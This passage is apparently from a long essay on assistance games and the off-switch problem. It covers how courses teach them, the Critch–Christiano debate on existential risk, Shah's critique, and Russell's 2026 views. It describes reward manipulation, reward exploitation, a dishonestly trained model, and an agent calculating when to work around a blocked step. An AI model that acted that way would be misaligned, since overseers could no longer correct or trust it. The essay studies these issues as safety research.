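That last requirement is much stricter than anything in the robotics research. A robot that met it would always include the true goal among the goals it considered, though it could still misread people if its human model was wrong. No working system comes close to meeting it, and even the Minecraft assistant considered only different houses as possible goals.

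*Human Compatible* and the textbook give the same diagnosis but differ in emphasis. In *Human Compatible*, Russell tries to persuade readers that advanced AI is a serious risk to humanity. He answers people who dismiss the risk, calls for tighter governance of AI, and asks how much autonomy people should hand over. The textbook contains the same warning, but it starts with examples about cars and chess and presents uncertainty about objectives as a better way to do AI.

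This makes the textbook's argument easier for a sceptic to accept. When *Human Compatible* came out, David Leslie objected in *Nature* that Russell hadn't shown that a second intelligent species would ever arrive. In the *New York Times*, Melanie Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would have common sense and social judgement. Neither objection helps an engineer decide how hard a car should brake.

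Even Russell and Norvig, who wrote the textbook together, don't seem equally worried. In a talk about the new edition, Norvig said that the difficult part of AI is deciding what to optimise. But according to the published summary, he didn't consider robots taking over the world a critical problem. He was more concerned about unintended effects and cheap surveillance for totalitarian governments.

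Russell has also used the more practical argument himself. In *If We Succeed*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell (2022) predicts that the standard model will become steadily less workable in real applications because people can't specify objectives completely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, another of his essays, connects the standard model to Aristotle's remark that people deliberate about means and take the end for granted.

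### Introductory courses

Russell and Dawn Song taught CS 188, Berkeley's introductory course, in spring 2021, using the fourth edition. Daniel Filan was one of the teaching assistants. In the first lecture, Russell and Song put the value of human-level AI at $13,500 trillion or more, and then asked "What if we succeed?" They then cited Turing's prediction that machines would take control, and finished by presenting the three principles as "a new model for AI". They described the standard model as the special case in which a person can program the objective exactly and correctly.

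The rest of an introductory course has to teach that special case. In their lecture on rational decisions, Russell and Song told students, "We hard-wire utilities and let behaviors emerge". The off-switch game would have fit naturally in this lecture, since the textbook puts it in the chapter on simple decisions, but the slides don't include it. They do teach one reason for doubt, the "optimizer's curse". If someone uses imperfect estimates to pick the best of many investments, the chosen one will usually do worse than estimated, because an investment is more likely to be picked if its estimate is too high. This is a reason to doubt the predicted profits, but it doesn't make a machine uncertain about whether its owner wants profits.

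Dragan and Abbeel taught the same course, *CS 188*, the following autumn. In the opening lecture (Dragan and Abbeel, 2021), they defined rationality as "maximally achieving pre-defined goals" and put the words "Maximize Your Expected Utility" on six slides. They also promised to discuss what people should worry about and how to fix it, but the slides contain no written answer. They recommended Russell and Norvig's book but didn't require it.

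Dragan and Abbeel introduced AI as the pursuit of known goals, but this doesn't show that they had lost interest in hidden ones. Students need to understand MDPs before POMDPs, and both before they can understand how anyone solves an assistance game. Dragan and Abbeel had also adapted their slides from older ones. Still, if two of the model's inventors started with known goals, other lecturers are unlikely to say much more about hidden ones.

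The assigned reading for MIT's lecture *A Quick Introduction to Game Theory* (2026) is three of the four main sections of the textbook's chapter on multiagent decisions, so it probably includes assistance games. The lecture covers games in which all players have the same payoff, and explains that one player can treat another's actions as communication. Those are two of the three parts of an assistance game. The third is that one player doesn't know the payoff, and no game in the slides has this feature. Most of the slides are about chess-like games and the prisoner's dilemma.

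Other courses assign all or part of the first chapter. In autumn 2024, UT Austin required students to read the section that, in the fourth edition, contains the criticism of the standard model. The rest of the chapter, including the gorilla problem, was optional, though the teachers recommended at least skimming it. *Tentative Course Schedule* (2025), for another introductory course, assigns all of chapter 1 for the first lecture. Stanford's *CS221* (2026) has no required textbook.

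The University of Lübeck in Germany went much further. In 2020 Tanya Braun ended a course on automated planning with a lecture called "Provably Beneficial AI", based partly on Russell's slides. Braun contrasted the first three editions of the textbook, where people give the machine its objective, with the fourth, where the objective is hidden. Her students saw the basic assistance game, the off switch, and an explanation of how a robot so unsure of people's preferences can do anything useful. If someone asks for coffee, the robot learns that they value coffee more than it had thought. It can then fetch the coffee and leave everything else as it was, so most of its remaining uncertainty doesn't matter.

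Braun also applied the idea to software that labels photographs. Designers usually treat all mistakes as equally bad, but labeling a person a gorilla is far worse than confusing two breeds of dog. Suppose a program assigns a 98% probability to a photo showing a gorilla and 2% to it showing a person. If every mistake has a penalty of 1 and answering "don't know" has a penalty of 0.1, the program should answer "gorilla", for an expected penalty of 0.02. If it instead assigns a 10% probability to the penalty for labeling a person a gorilla being 1,000, and 90% to it being 1, the expected penalty rises to 0.02 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000), or about 2, so the program should answer "don't know" and ask someone.

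Braun's summary slide included the line "It isn't 'AI safety' or 'AI Ethics,' it's AI". This sums up the textbook's position and is close to what CHAI wanted when it tried to make the model normal in mainstream research. The second half of the lecture was about robots that behave in ways people can understand and predict. A year later, the University of Lübeck had moved the three principles and the assistance game into its lecture on complex decisions. The off-switch problem was still in a course on intelligent agents there in 2023–24.

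### Courses on robots and people

Human-robot interaction courses are a more natural place to teach assistance games, but they reach fewer people. Georgia Tech's *CS 7648 Syllabus* (2026), for example, describes a course for graduate students who already know machine learning and reinforcement learning. There is still demand for the subject. *Review of Algorithmic Human-Robot Interaction (CS 294-115) at Berkeley* (2016), written by a student, describes a packed room on the first day of Dragan's 2016 course.

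Andrea Bajcsy, who helped develop robots that learn from being pushed, teaches *Human Robot Interaction* at Carnegie Mellon. The course begins with decisions by a single agent, then moves to POMDPs, Bayesian inference and working out what a person intends. The readings on learning rewards include maximum-entropy IRL, which uses much the same exp(βQ) model of people that assistance games often use. These lessons teach students how a robot can infer a hidden goal from someone's behaviour. They cover the first two features of the safety argument, which are also the two that roboticists have used most.

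The description of UMass Amherst's *CS 690*, a 2024 course on human-centric machine learning, justifies teaching IRL and value alignment much as the textbook does. It explains that machine learning normally assumes somebody supplies the objective, but that this is often infeasible, so machines have to infer objectives from human data. The stated purpose is "both safety and practicality", the same two reasons Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave in 2016.

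### Courses on the risks of AI

A class on the effects of AI at Rose-Hulman, an engineering college in Indiana, discussed an article by Russell in November 2024. Rose-Hulman's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opens with Russell's question of whether people should worry about long-term risks from superintelligent AI. It lists common reasons for not worrying, such as "we can just switch it off", and then presents CIRL and the off-switch game as a possible solution.

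The slides also cover an argument about ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to maximize the reward it receives from a signal. If a person supplies the signal, a clever machine might manipulate that person into always sending the maximum. A CIRL machine has no such motive, because it treats the signal only as evidence about what the person wants. If it forced someone to press "good", the press would no longer be evidence of what the person wants, so the machine would gain nothing and lose a source of information. The argument is sound as long as the machine understands that its interference made the signal worthless.

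The class also discussed why CIRL might work in practice. Machines have a huge record of human behaviour to learn from, and companies can make money from products that understand what people want. One obstacle discussed was that people's preferences conflict, and another was that some people are evil.

Eric Nalisnick's lecture at the University of Amsterdam, *The Off-Switch Problem*, covers the off-switch game alongside research on corrigibility and human control. Nalisnick asked how to design incentives so that a machine accepts shutdown even if it must give up a lot of future reward. Students therefore see the assistance game as one of several approaches to the problem, which gives them a better picture of the field than if it were presented as the answer.

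Many discussions of alignment leave out assistance games. In *Value Alignment*, a lecture for Stanford's course on reinforcement learning, Hu (2026) asked whether an AI agent should do what its user intends, what the user prefers, what is in the user's interest, or what is morally right. Hu pointed out that the first three ignore everyone except the user. An assistance game with one person also ignores other people, unless that person cares about them. A UC San Diego lecture on existential risk in autumn 2025 listed an off switch among the proposed ways to prevent a catastrophe, alongside stopping AI development. *Preferences*, a section of the textbook AI Safety Book, distinguishes the preferences people state from the ones their choices reveal and the ones they would have with perfect information and judgement. Russell's third principle starts from revealed preferences, so students of that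 book learn early on why behaviour may be a poor guide to what people would want if they knew more.

The table compares the lectures whose slides are most relevant to the model.

| Lecture | Is the goal hidden from the machine? | Is there an off switch? | Reading or source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, first lecture (Russell and Song) | Yes | No | Fourth edition |
| Berkeley, rational decisions (Russell and Song) | No | No | Fourth edition |
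| Berkeley, first lecture (Dragan and Abbeel) | No | No | Textbook optional |
| Game theory (MIT) | No | No | Fourth edition, sections 18.1–3 |
| Lübeck, 2020 (Braun) | Yes | Yes | Slides by Russell and others |
| Effects of AI (Rose-Hulman) | Yes | Yes | Article by Russell |

Lecturers who teach the off switch tend to leave out the conditions under which the result holds. One of Braun's slides lists as theorems that the robot has a positive incentive to let people switch it off and that the robot is provably beneficial. Neither theorem mentions that the person has to judge well enough for waiting to be worthwhile. The Rose-Hulman slides state simply that CIRL "can solve this problem". Slides are abbreviated, and lecturers may explain the conditions aloud. Still, these slides present the veto without the mathematics that limits it, whereas roboticists mostly dropped the veto and kept the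 mathematics. A student could come away believing that researchers solved the shutdown problem in 2016.

### From the classroom to research

Much of the early uptake of assistance games came before the textbook, so the textbook can't explain it. Bajcsy and colleagues published their work on pushes in 2017, Reddy and colleagues trained their copilot in 2018, and Carroll and colleagues had people play Overcooked in 2019. In the courses with the clearest links to the model, ideas have mostly moved from research into teaching. Russell, Dragan, Abbeel and Bajcsy all lectured on a subject they had helped create, and Filan was already one of Russell's doctoral students when he worked on CS 188.

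Students who started with the fourth edition in 2020 could have finished a doctorate by now, so the edition could have influenced research. Newman's 2024 thesis on household robots cites the CIRL paper, but the citation doesn't show whether Newman first learned of the idea from a textbook, a lecture or a supervisor. Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers about where they learned about assistance games, or compared students who used the third edition with those who used the fourth.

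## Does better assistance reduce the risk of catastrophe?

Hadfield-Menell thinks research on assistance can reduce existential risk. In June 2021 he told Filan that the benefits of assistance games for existential risk extend from their benefits for ordinary systems, but that building today's systems as solutions to assistance games would not meaningfully reduce that risk on its own.

### From practical benefits to existential ones

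Hadfield-Menell's argument for the link concerns the mistakes people make when they give a machine a goal. These mistakes are easy to correct in a laboratory. When he worked on robot motion as a student, he was responsible for checking that his tests measured what he wanted, and he could repeat an experiment that went wrong, so he did not need a theory of how to choose the goal. Outside the laboratory, designers often have to get the details right the first time. An assistance game includes the person who sets the goal, so researchers can use it to study how that choice goes wrong and which ways of setting goals tolerate mistakes.

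Hadfield-Menell described supervised learning, in which a machine learns from examples that people have labeled, as one language for setting goals. It works well for photographs, because a company can pay many people with little training to label them. But a company like Facebook has no equally good language for describing the content it wants to recommend, so it relies on how users behave. He hoped that work on assistance games would let such companies give their systems richer goals. He also thought it would build continuing oversight into the mathematics, since companies keep adjusting their systems after release.

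An assistance-game system would have to track its uncertainty about what people want, presumably by Bayesian inference, and he thought existing methods could not do this well enough for a system capable of threatening humanity. He therefore called assistance games primarily an analytical tool. They can show what is likely to fail and what a safe interaction with an advanced system would look like, but not how to build such a system. For existential risk, he thought their main use at the time was to identify research worth funding, above all on estimating uncertainty about people's goals.

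By that standard, some of the robotics research contributes much more than the rest. A robot arm that keeps only its best guess about what its owner wants may be a good product, but it does nothing about the problem Hadfield-Menell identified. AssistanceZero makes real progress on that problem, although its possible goals were all houses to build.

The extension from ordinary systems to very capable ones also requires that people can still judge what the machine is doing. In his lecture slides *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer doubts that they could. He compares asking people for feedback on a far more capable AI's decisions to asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can give useful feedback on whether to have dinner or go to the park first, but that doesn't help with the choice of country. In the off-switch game, a person in the dog's position would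 press the switch more or less at random, so the machine would have no reason to wait for the person's decision.

Conitzer also asks whether researchers move too easily between theories of abstract superintelligence and today's language models. The same question applies to robots. A household robot's owner knows where the mugs go, so experiments with these robots can't show what happens when the person no longer understands the choice.

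### Critch's scores

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Andrew Critch (2020) scored ten research areas by how much contributions to them would help prevent human extinction or something comparably bad. He also scored how much someone concerned about that risk could learn from working in each area. He called the scores entirely subjective. Six of the areas are below, each with the work on assistance that fits it best.

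| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Related work on assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 4/10 | Inferring a reward from behaviour |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2/10 | 6/10 | Training partners for Overcooked |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4/10 | 4/10 | Inverse reward design |
| Human-robot interaction | 6/10 | 7/10 | Shared control and learning from pushes |
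| Computational social choice | 7/10 | 7/10 | One robot serving several people |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 | Robots that explain what they have inferred |

Critch gave preference learning the lowest score because he expected companies to use it mainly to model consumers just well enough to sell them products and get them to click on advertisements. He accepted that it helps with alignment, but he thought progress in alignment was also generally unhelpful to existential safety because it would let companies release powerful systems sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on treaties. He also did not think the area needed more people, since advertisers would pay for it anyway.

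He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score for a similar reason. He thought its most likely use was to help companies run fleets of machines that interact quickly and might endanger society. Research on cooperation could prevent destructive conflicts between such fleets, but it could also help machines cooperate in ways that exclude people.

Critch gave human-robot interaction a much higher score because of its effect on researchers. He wanted most people in AI to move into it, because they would then have to think more often about real people and their "desires, values, and vulnerabilities". He thought there was a better than 1% chance of such a shift if, say, 100 more researchers made it their goal. He also thought the field offered a useful lesson about scale, because a robot can move in more ways than the person beside it can consciously follow, much as humanity may be unable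 to follow everything future AI does. His main reservation was that some researchers in the field study how robots can deceive people.

These reasons make it hard to score an assistance game. A robot that learns from being pushed counts as both preference learning and human-robot interaction, so the same paper could get 1 for the first or 6 for the second. Critch judged preference learning by what companies would do with the results, and human-robot interaction by how the work would affect the people doing it. A better robot helper would also speed up product development. And if the benefit comes from thinking about real people, it doesn't depend on using CIRL. Researchers would get it from watching twelve people struggle to push a robot arm in the right direction, but not from training agents only with copies of themselves in 10¹⁷ kitchens.

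Critch thought technical research could help most by preparing for what the public and governments will demand of AI. A company can dismiss a demand as impossible more easily when the methods for meeting it are ten years away than when they are one year away or already exist. Researchers who develop those methods early make it easier for governments to insist on them. For assistance games, the obvious method to develop is a reliable way to stop a machine that could resist, which roboticists mostly left out.

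In a comment on Critch's post, Filan objected that many demands for accountability are unjust or do little for safety. For example, established companies sometimes influence their regulator to write rules that are lenient for them and strict for new competitors. Filan wanted researchers to help meet only legitimate demands. This is a reasonable condition, but it requires researchers to make a political judgement that their technical training doesn't prepare them for.

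### Safer products, or just earlier ones?

In the comments on Critch's post, Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, made the main case against the low score for preference learning. He argued that AI systems may end up trying to do things that nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than people. Designers with better control over what their systems try to do would be less likely to produce such systems, and Christiano called this "a direct path for impact".

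Critch and Christiano also disagreed about what happens when research makes AI more reliable. Critch assumed that companies release a product once it reaches a certain level of reliability, while Christiano thought they were more likely to weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. They were discussing systems that face unfamiliar conditions, but the same question applies to systems that learn what people want.

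Suppose a product's reliability and speed both start at 0 and rise by one point a year, and new research then adds two points to its reliability. A company that releases the product when its reliability reaches 7 can now do so after five years instead of seven, but the product is no more reliable than it would have been without the research. A company that waits until the two scores add up to 14 releases it after six years instead of seven, with a reliability of 8 instead of 7. The research brings the release forward in both cases, but it makes the released product safer only in the second, which is Christiano's case.

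Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real release decisions that he could roughly treat it as the only factor. A decision by OpenAI in September 2026 gives him some support, though one case can't establish how companies usually choose. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the company called off the release because the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. OpenAI seems to have applied a minimum standard, and better alignment research might have let it release the model on time. But the case also shows why Christiano cares about such research, since OpenAI had trained a dishonest model without wanting to.

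Critch thought there could be a catastrophe even if each machine did what its user wanted. He compared giving everyone an aligned assistant to "turning up the volume" on each person's ability to act, which might only make a society that is heading for disaster get there faster. He wanted systems to fit into society by letting other people see what they are doing and that it is fair. He thought existential failure was most likely to come from causes other than systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

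Christiano was more hopeful about existing institutions. He expected that firms and governments could use aligned AI just as individuals could, and that people's AI systems could represent them in markets and democracies. He agreed that improving those institutions was important but didn't think computer scientists were the best people to do it. A one-person assistance game helps with Christiano's problem much more than with Critch's, since the assistant serves only its user.

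Six years later, Christiano doesn't think researchers have completed the direct path. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and has joined OpenAI's board, but he spoke as a private citizen in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). According to the interview's summary, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He expects that better methods of grading models' work, and fixes for models that exploit flaws in their rewards, will help for the next few generations of models. After that, he hopes AI systems will find the solution themselves.

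A model that exploits its reward is a more capable version of the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt, so practical and long-term safety research overlap here. But Christiano expects the practical fixes to stop helping, possibly soon. He thinks there is a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

### Does the theory apply to trained networks?

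Rohin Shah has a different reason for not working on assistance games. He considers them a good description of what people want from AI, but has called them "math poetry" because they don't show how to build it. The resulting machine would do many of the things safety researchers hope for if designers got the set of possible goals and the model of human behaviour exactly right, but nobody knows how to do that.

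Someone replied to Shah that a standard human model might be especially bad at learning what people think of extreme futures. Hardly anyone tries to write a program that would bring about utopia, and a machine that assumes people act roughly in line with their goals could take this as evidence that they don't want one. Shah answered that any realistic system would also learn from what people say, and people can tell it which futures would be terrible, though he admitted that the machine couldn't trust everything they said. The example suggests that a human model could work well for loading a dishwasher and fail badly on questions that affect all of humanity.

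Shah's larger objection comes from how developers now make capable systems. Training searches for a program, stored in a network's numerical weights, that behaves well on the training examples. The intelligence is in the program the search finds, so to be safe in the way an assistance game describes, that program would itself have to stay uncertain about what people want and learn from what they do. Training tests only how the program behaves, and many programs can behave identically on the same examples.

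Suppose a company trains an assistant to check with users before it deletes anything. Training could produce a program that estimates what the user wants and asks when it is unsure, or one that asks whenever the user's message contains the word "delete". If every deletion request in training contained that word, the company couldn't tell which program it had. When a user later types "free up some space", the first program asks which files to remove, while the second removes some without asking.

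This argument affects the off-switch result more than the robots that estimate a few weights. Those robots update θ by a rule that a roboticist wrote, so the roboticist knows they use it. When developers train a large network to accept shutdown, they know only that it did so in training.

Shah thought very capable AI would probably arrive before anyone had good methods for keeping explicit probabilities over complicated goals. He said he would be keen on assistance games if developers were getting their results from explicit planning or search.

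One critic wrote that Russell's agenda was "now widely seen as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning", citing Shah and another safety researcher. Filan checked the sources and found that neither supported the claim. On the page linked for the second researcher, Filan could find criticism of the agenda but nothing about its relevance to deep learning. The link for Shah led to reviews, one of which described a paper that had applied deep reinforcement learning to a CIRL-like problem. The closest support was a remark that assistance games would require a shift in the entire way people do AI. Filan pointed out that in 2016, making language models the main business of AI would also have required such a shift, yet research on them was still relevant to deep learning.

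Shah agreed that the critic had misrepresented him. He divided the alignment problem into deciding what an AI system should do and making it do that. Assistance games are an answer to the first part and deep learning to the second, so people can use deep learning to solve assistance games, as he and his colleagues had done. He was still mildly against further work on assistance games, because he considered the second part more urgent.

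When asked directly, the other researcher said with moderate confidence that he did think the agenda was mostly irrelevant. So the critic was right about one of the two people, though the link didn't show it. Two opinions are also not much evidence of what is "widely seen".

AssistanceZero has since shown on a larger scale that deep learning can solve assistance games, which makes "mostly irrelevant" hard to defend as a claim about methods. The phrase is more convincing as a criticism of the safety argument, because ordinary training does not ensure that a network defers for the reason given in the off-switch game.

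Shah also said that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude had turned out much like assistants, and he counted this as a successful prediction by the theory. But he doubted that CHAI's work on CIRL had done much to bring this about, so in hindsight the research looked less useful to him. He gave Russell more credit for criticising rewards that programmers write by hand. Developers have since turned to human feedback, and CHAI did a lot of the early work on that.

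### Russell's position in 2026

Russell's recent comments sound at first as if he has given up on the project. The Information interviewed him for *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* shortly after OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, and he said of the decision, "I think it's about time".

The Ukrainian news site InternetUA gave a fuller account of the interview in *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* ("It is impossible to align AI fully with human interests", 2026). Russell said that he first used the term "alignment" for this problem in 2014 and now regrets it, because it leads people to think that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want and helps them get it. He considers such a machine unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

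He illustrated the difficulty with a robot that can only move around a laboratory. People can safely tell it to go to the lift, greet a visitor and bring the visitor back, because they can foresee nearly everything it might do. They can't do this for a far more capable system that acts in the outside world, so an exact instruction becomes dangerous in the way King Midas's wish was.

Russell has changed his vocabulary more than his view. The CIRL paper presented the assistance game as a definition of the value alignment problem, and he now regrets part of that name. But if perfect alignment were possible, a machine in an assistance game would eventually have no reason to keep listening to people. The impossibility he describes is therefore an argument for machines that are uncertain about what people want, provided they recognise how uncertain they should be.

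Russell's proposals to governments are less closely tied to his theory. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies slow down together when conditions are dangerous, as racing drivers do behind a safety car. Russell rejected the comparison, according to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026) ("Don't slow down, certify"). He wants companies to prove each new system safe before release, as aircraft makers must, even if the tests take more than a year. He argued that slowing down in the hope of finishing the safety work would be like Boeing releasing a new aircraft every year and hoping there had been time to test it.

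Certification would apply to any AI system, even if its developers knew nothing about assistance games. It also fits Critch's account of how research can help, since a government can't reasonably require a certificate that no developer knows how to earn. An assistance game could supply part of the standard by defining what a safe system should do. Inspectors would still face Shah's problem of finding out whether a trained network behaves that way for reasons that will also apply outside the tests.

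### Deference by rule

In a 2022 essay, Russell wrote that uncertainty about the true objective would make machines "more robust, controllable, and deferential". Microsoft is trying to keep people in control more directly, with written rules for its own models. It opened a draft of these rules, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, to public consultation in September 2026. The draft is 37 pages long and should guide the development of models from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

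According to Revell, the draft is meant to ensure that people keep meaningful control over the development of superintelligence. A simple rule for this purpose would require a model to always wait for a person's decision and to accept shutdown.

A machine that followed such a rule would defer however sure it was that the person was wrong. In the off-switch game, this sometimes makes the result worse. The robot that was 95% sure of its action expected 0.5 more from acting than from waiting for a person who erred 10% of the time. If its confidence is justified, people lose an average of 0.5 each time it defers.

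But suppose that the robot's confidence is sometimes the product of a fault, and that in those cases the action is really good only 60% of the time. Acting is then worth 2 and waiting is worth 5, so the rule gains people 3. If a fraction q of its confident judgements are faulty, the rule is better on average when

3q > 0.5 × (1 − q)

which means when q is above 1/7, or about 14%. The robot can't make this calculation reliably by itself, because a faulty judgement looks the same to it as a sound one. The designers can, and they may reasonably prefer the rule for a machine whose faults they don't yet understand. The more harm a wrong action could do, the smaller the share of faulty judgements needed to justify it.

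Developers still have to instill a written rule in the network, so Shah's second problem applies to it too. A model that stopped at every restriction in training might still treat an unfamiliar one as an obstacle to its task.

In an assistance game, a restriction would also give the agent information about what the person wants. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the person it works for would object to a step. People who object block the step 90% of the time, and people who don't object block it by accident 10% of the time. If the agent finds the step blocked, the probability of an objection rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. If the step is worth +10 to a person who doesn't object and −10 to one who does, its expected value falls from +6 to about −3.8, and the agent should stop.

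An agent that reasoned this way would have a motive to respect restrictions that no rule covers. But if it had started out 99% sure that nobody would object, the same block would raise the probability of an objection to only about 8%, and the agent would look for a way around the block. A rule against working around restrictions would still require it to stop. A developer could train a model to use uncertainty to decide when to ask and to follow a rule to stop when told, but the developer would have to check both behaviors in a network whose reasoning it didn't write.
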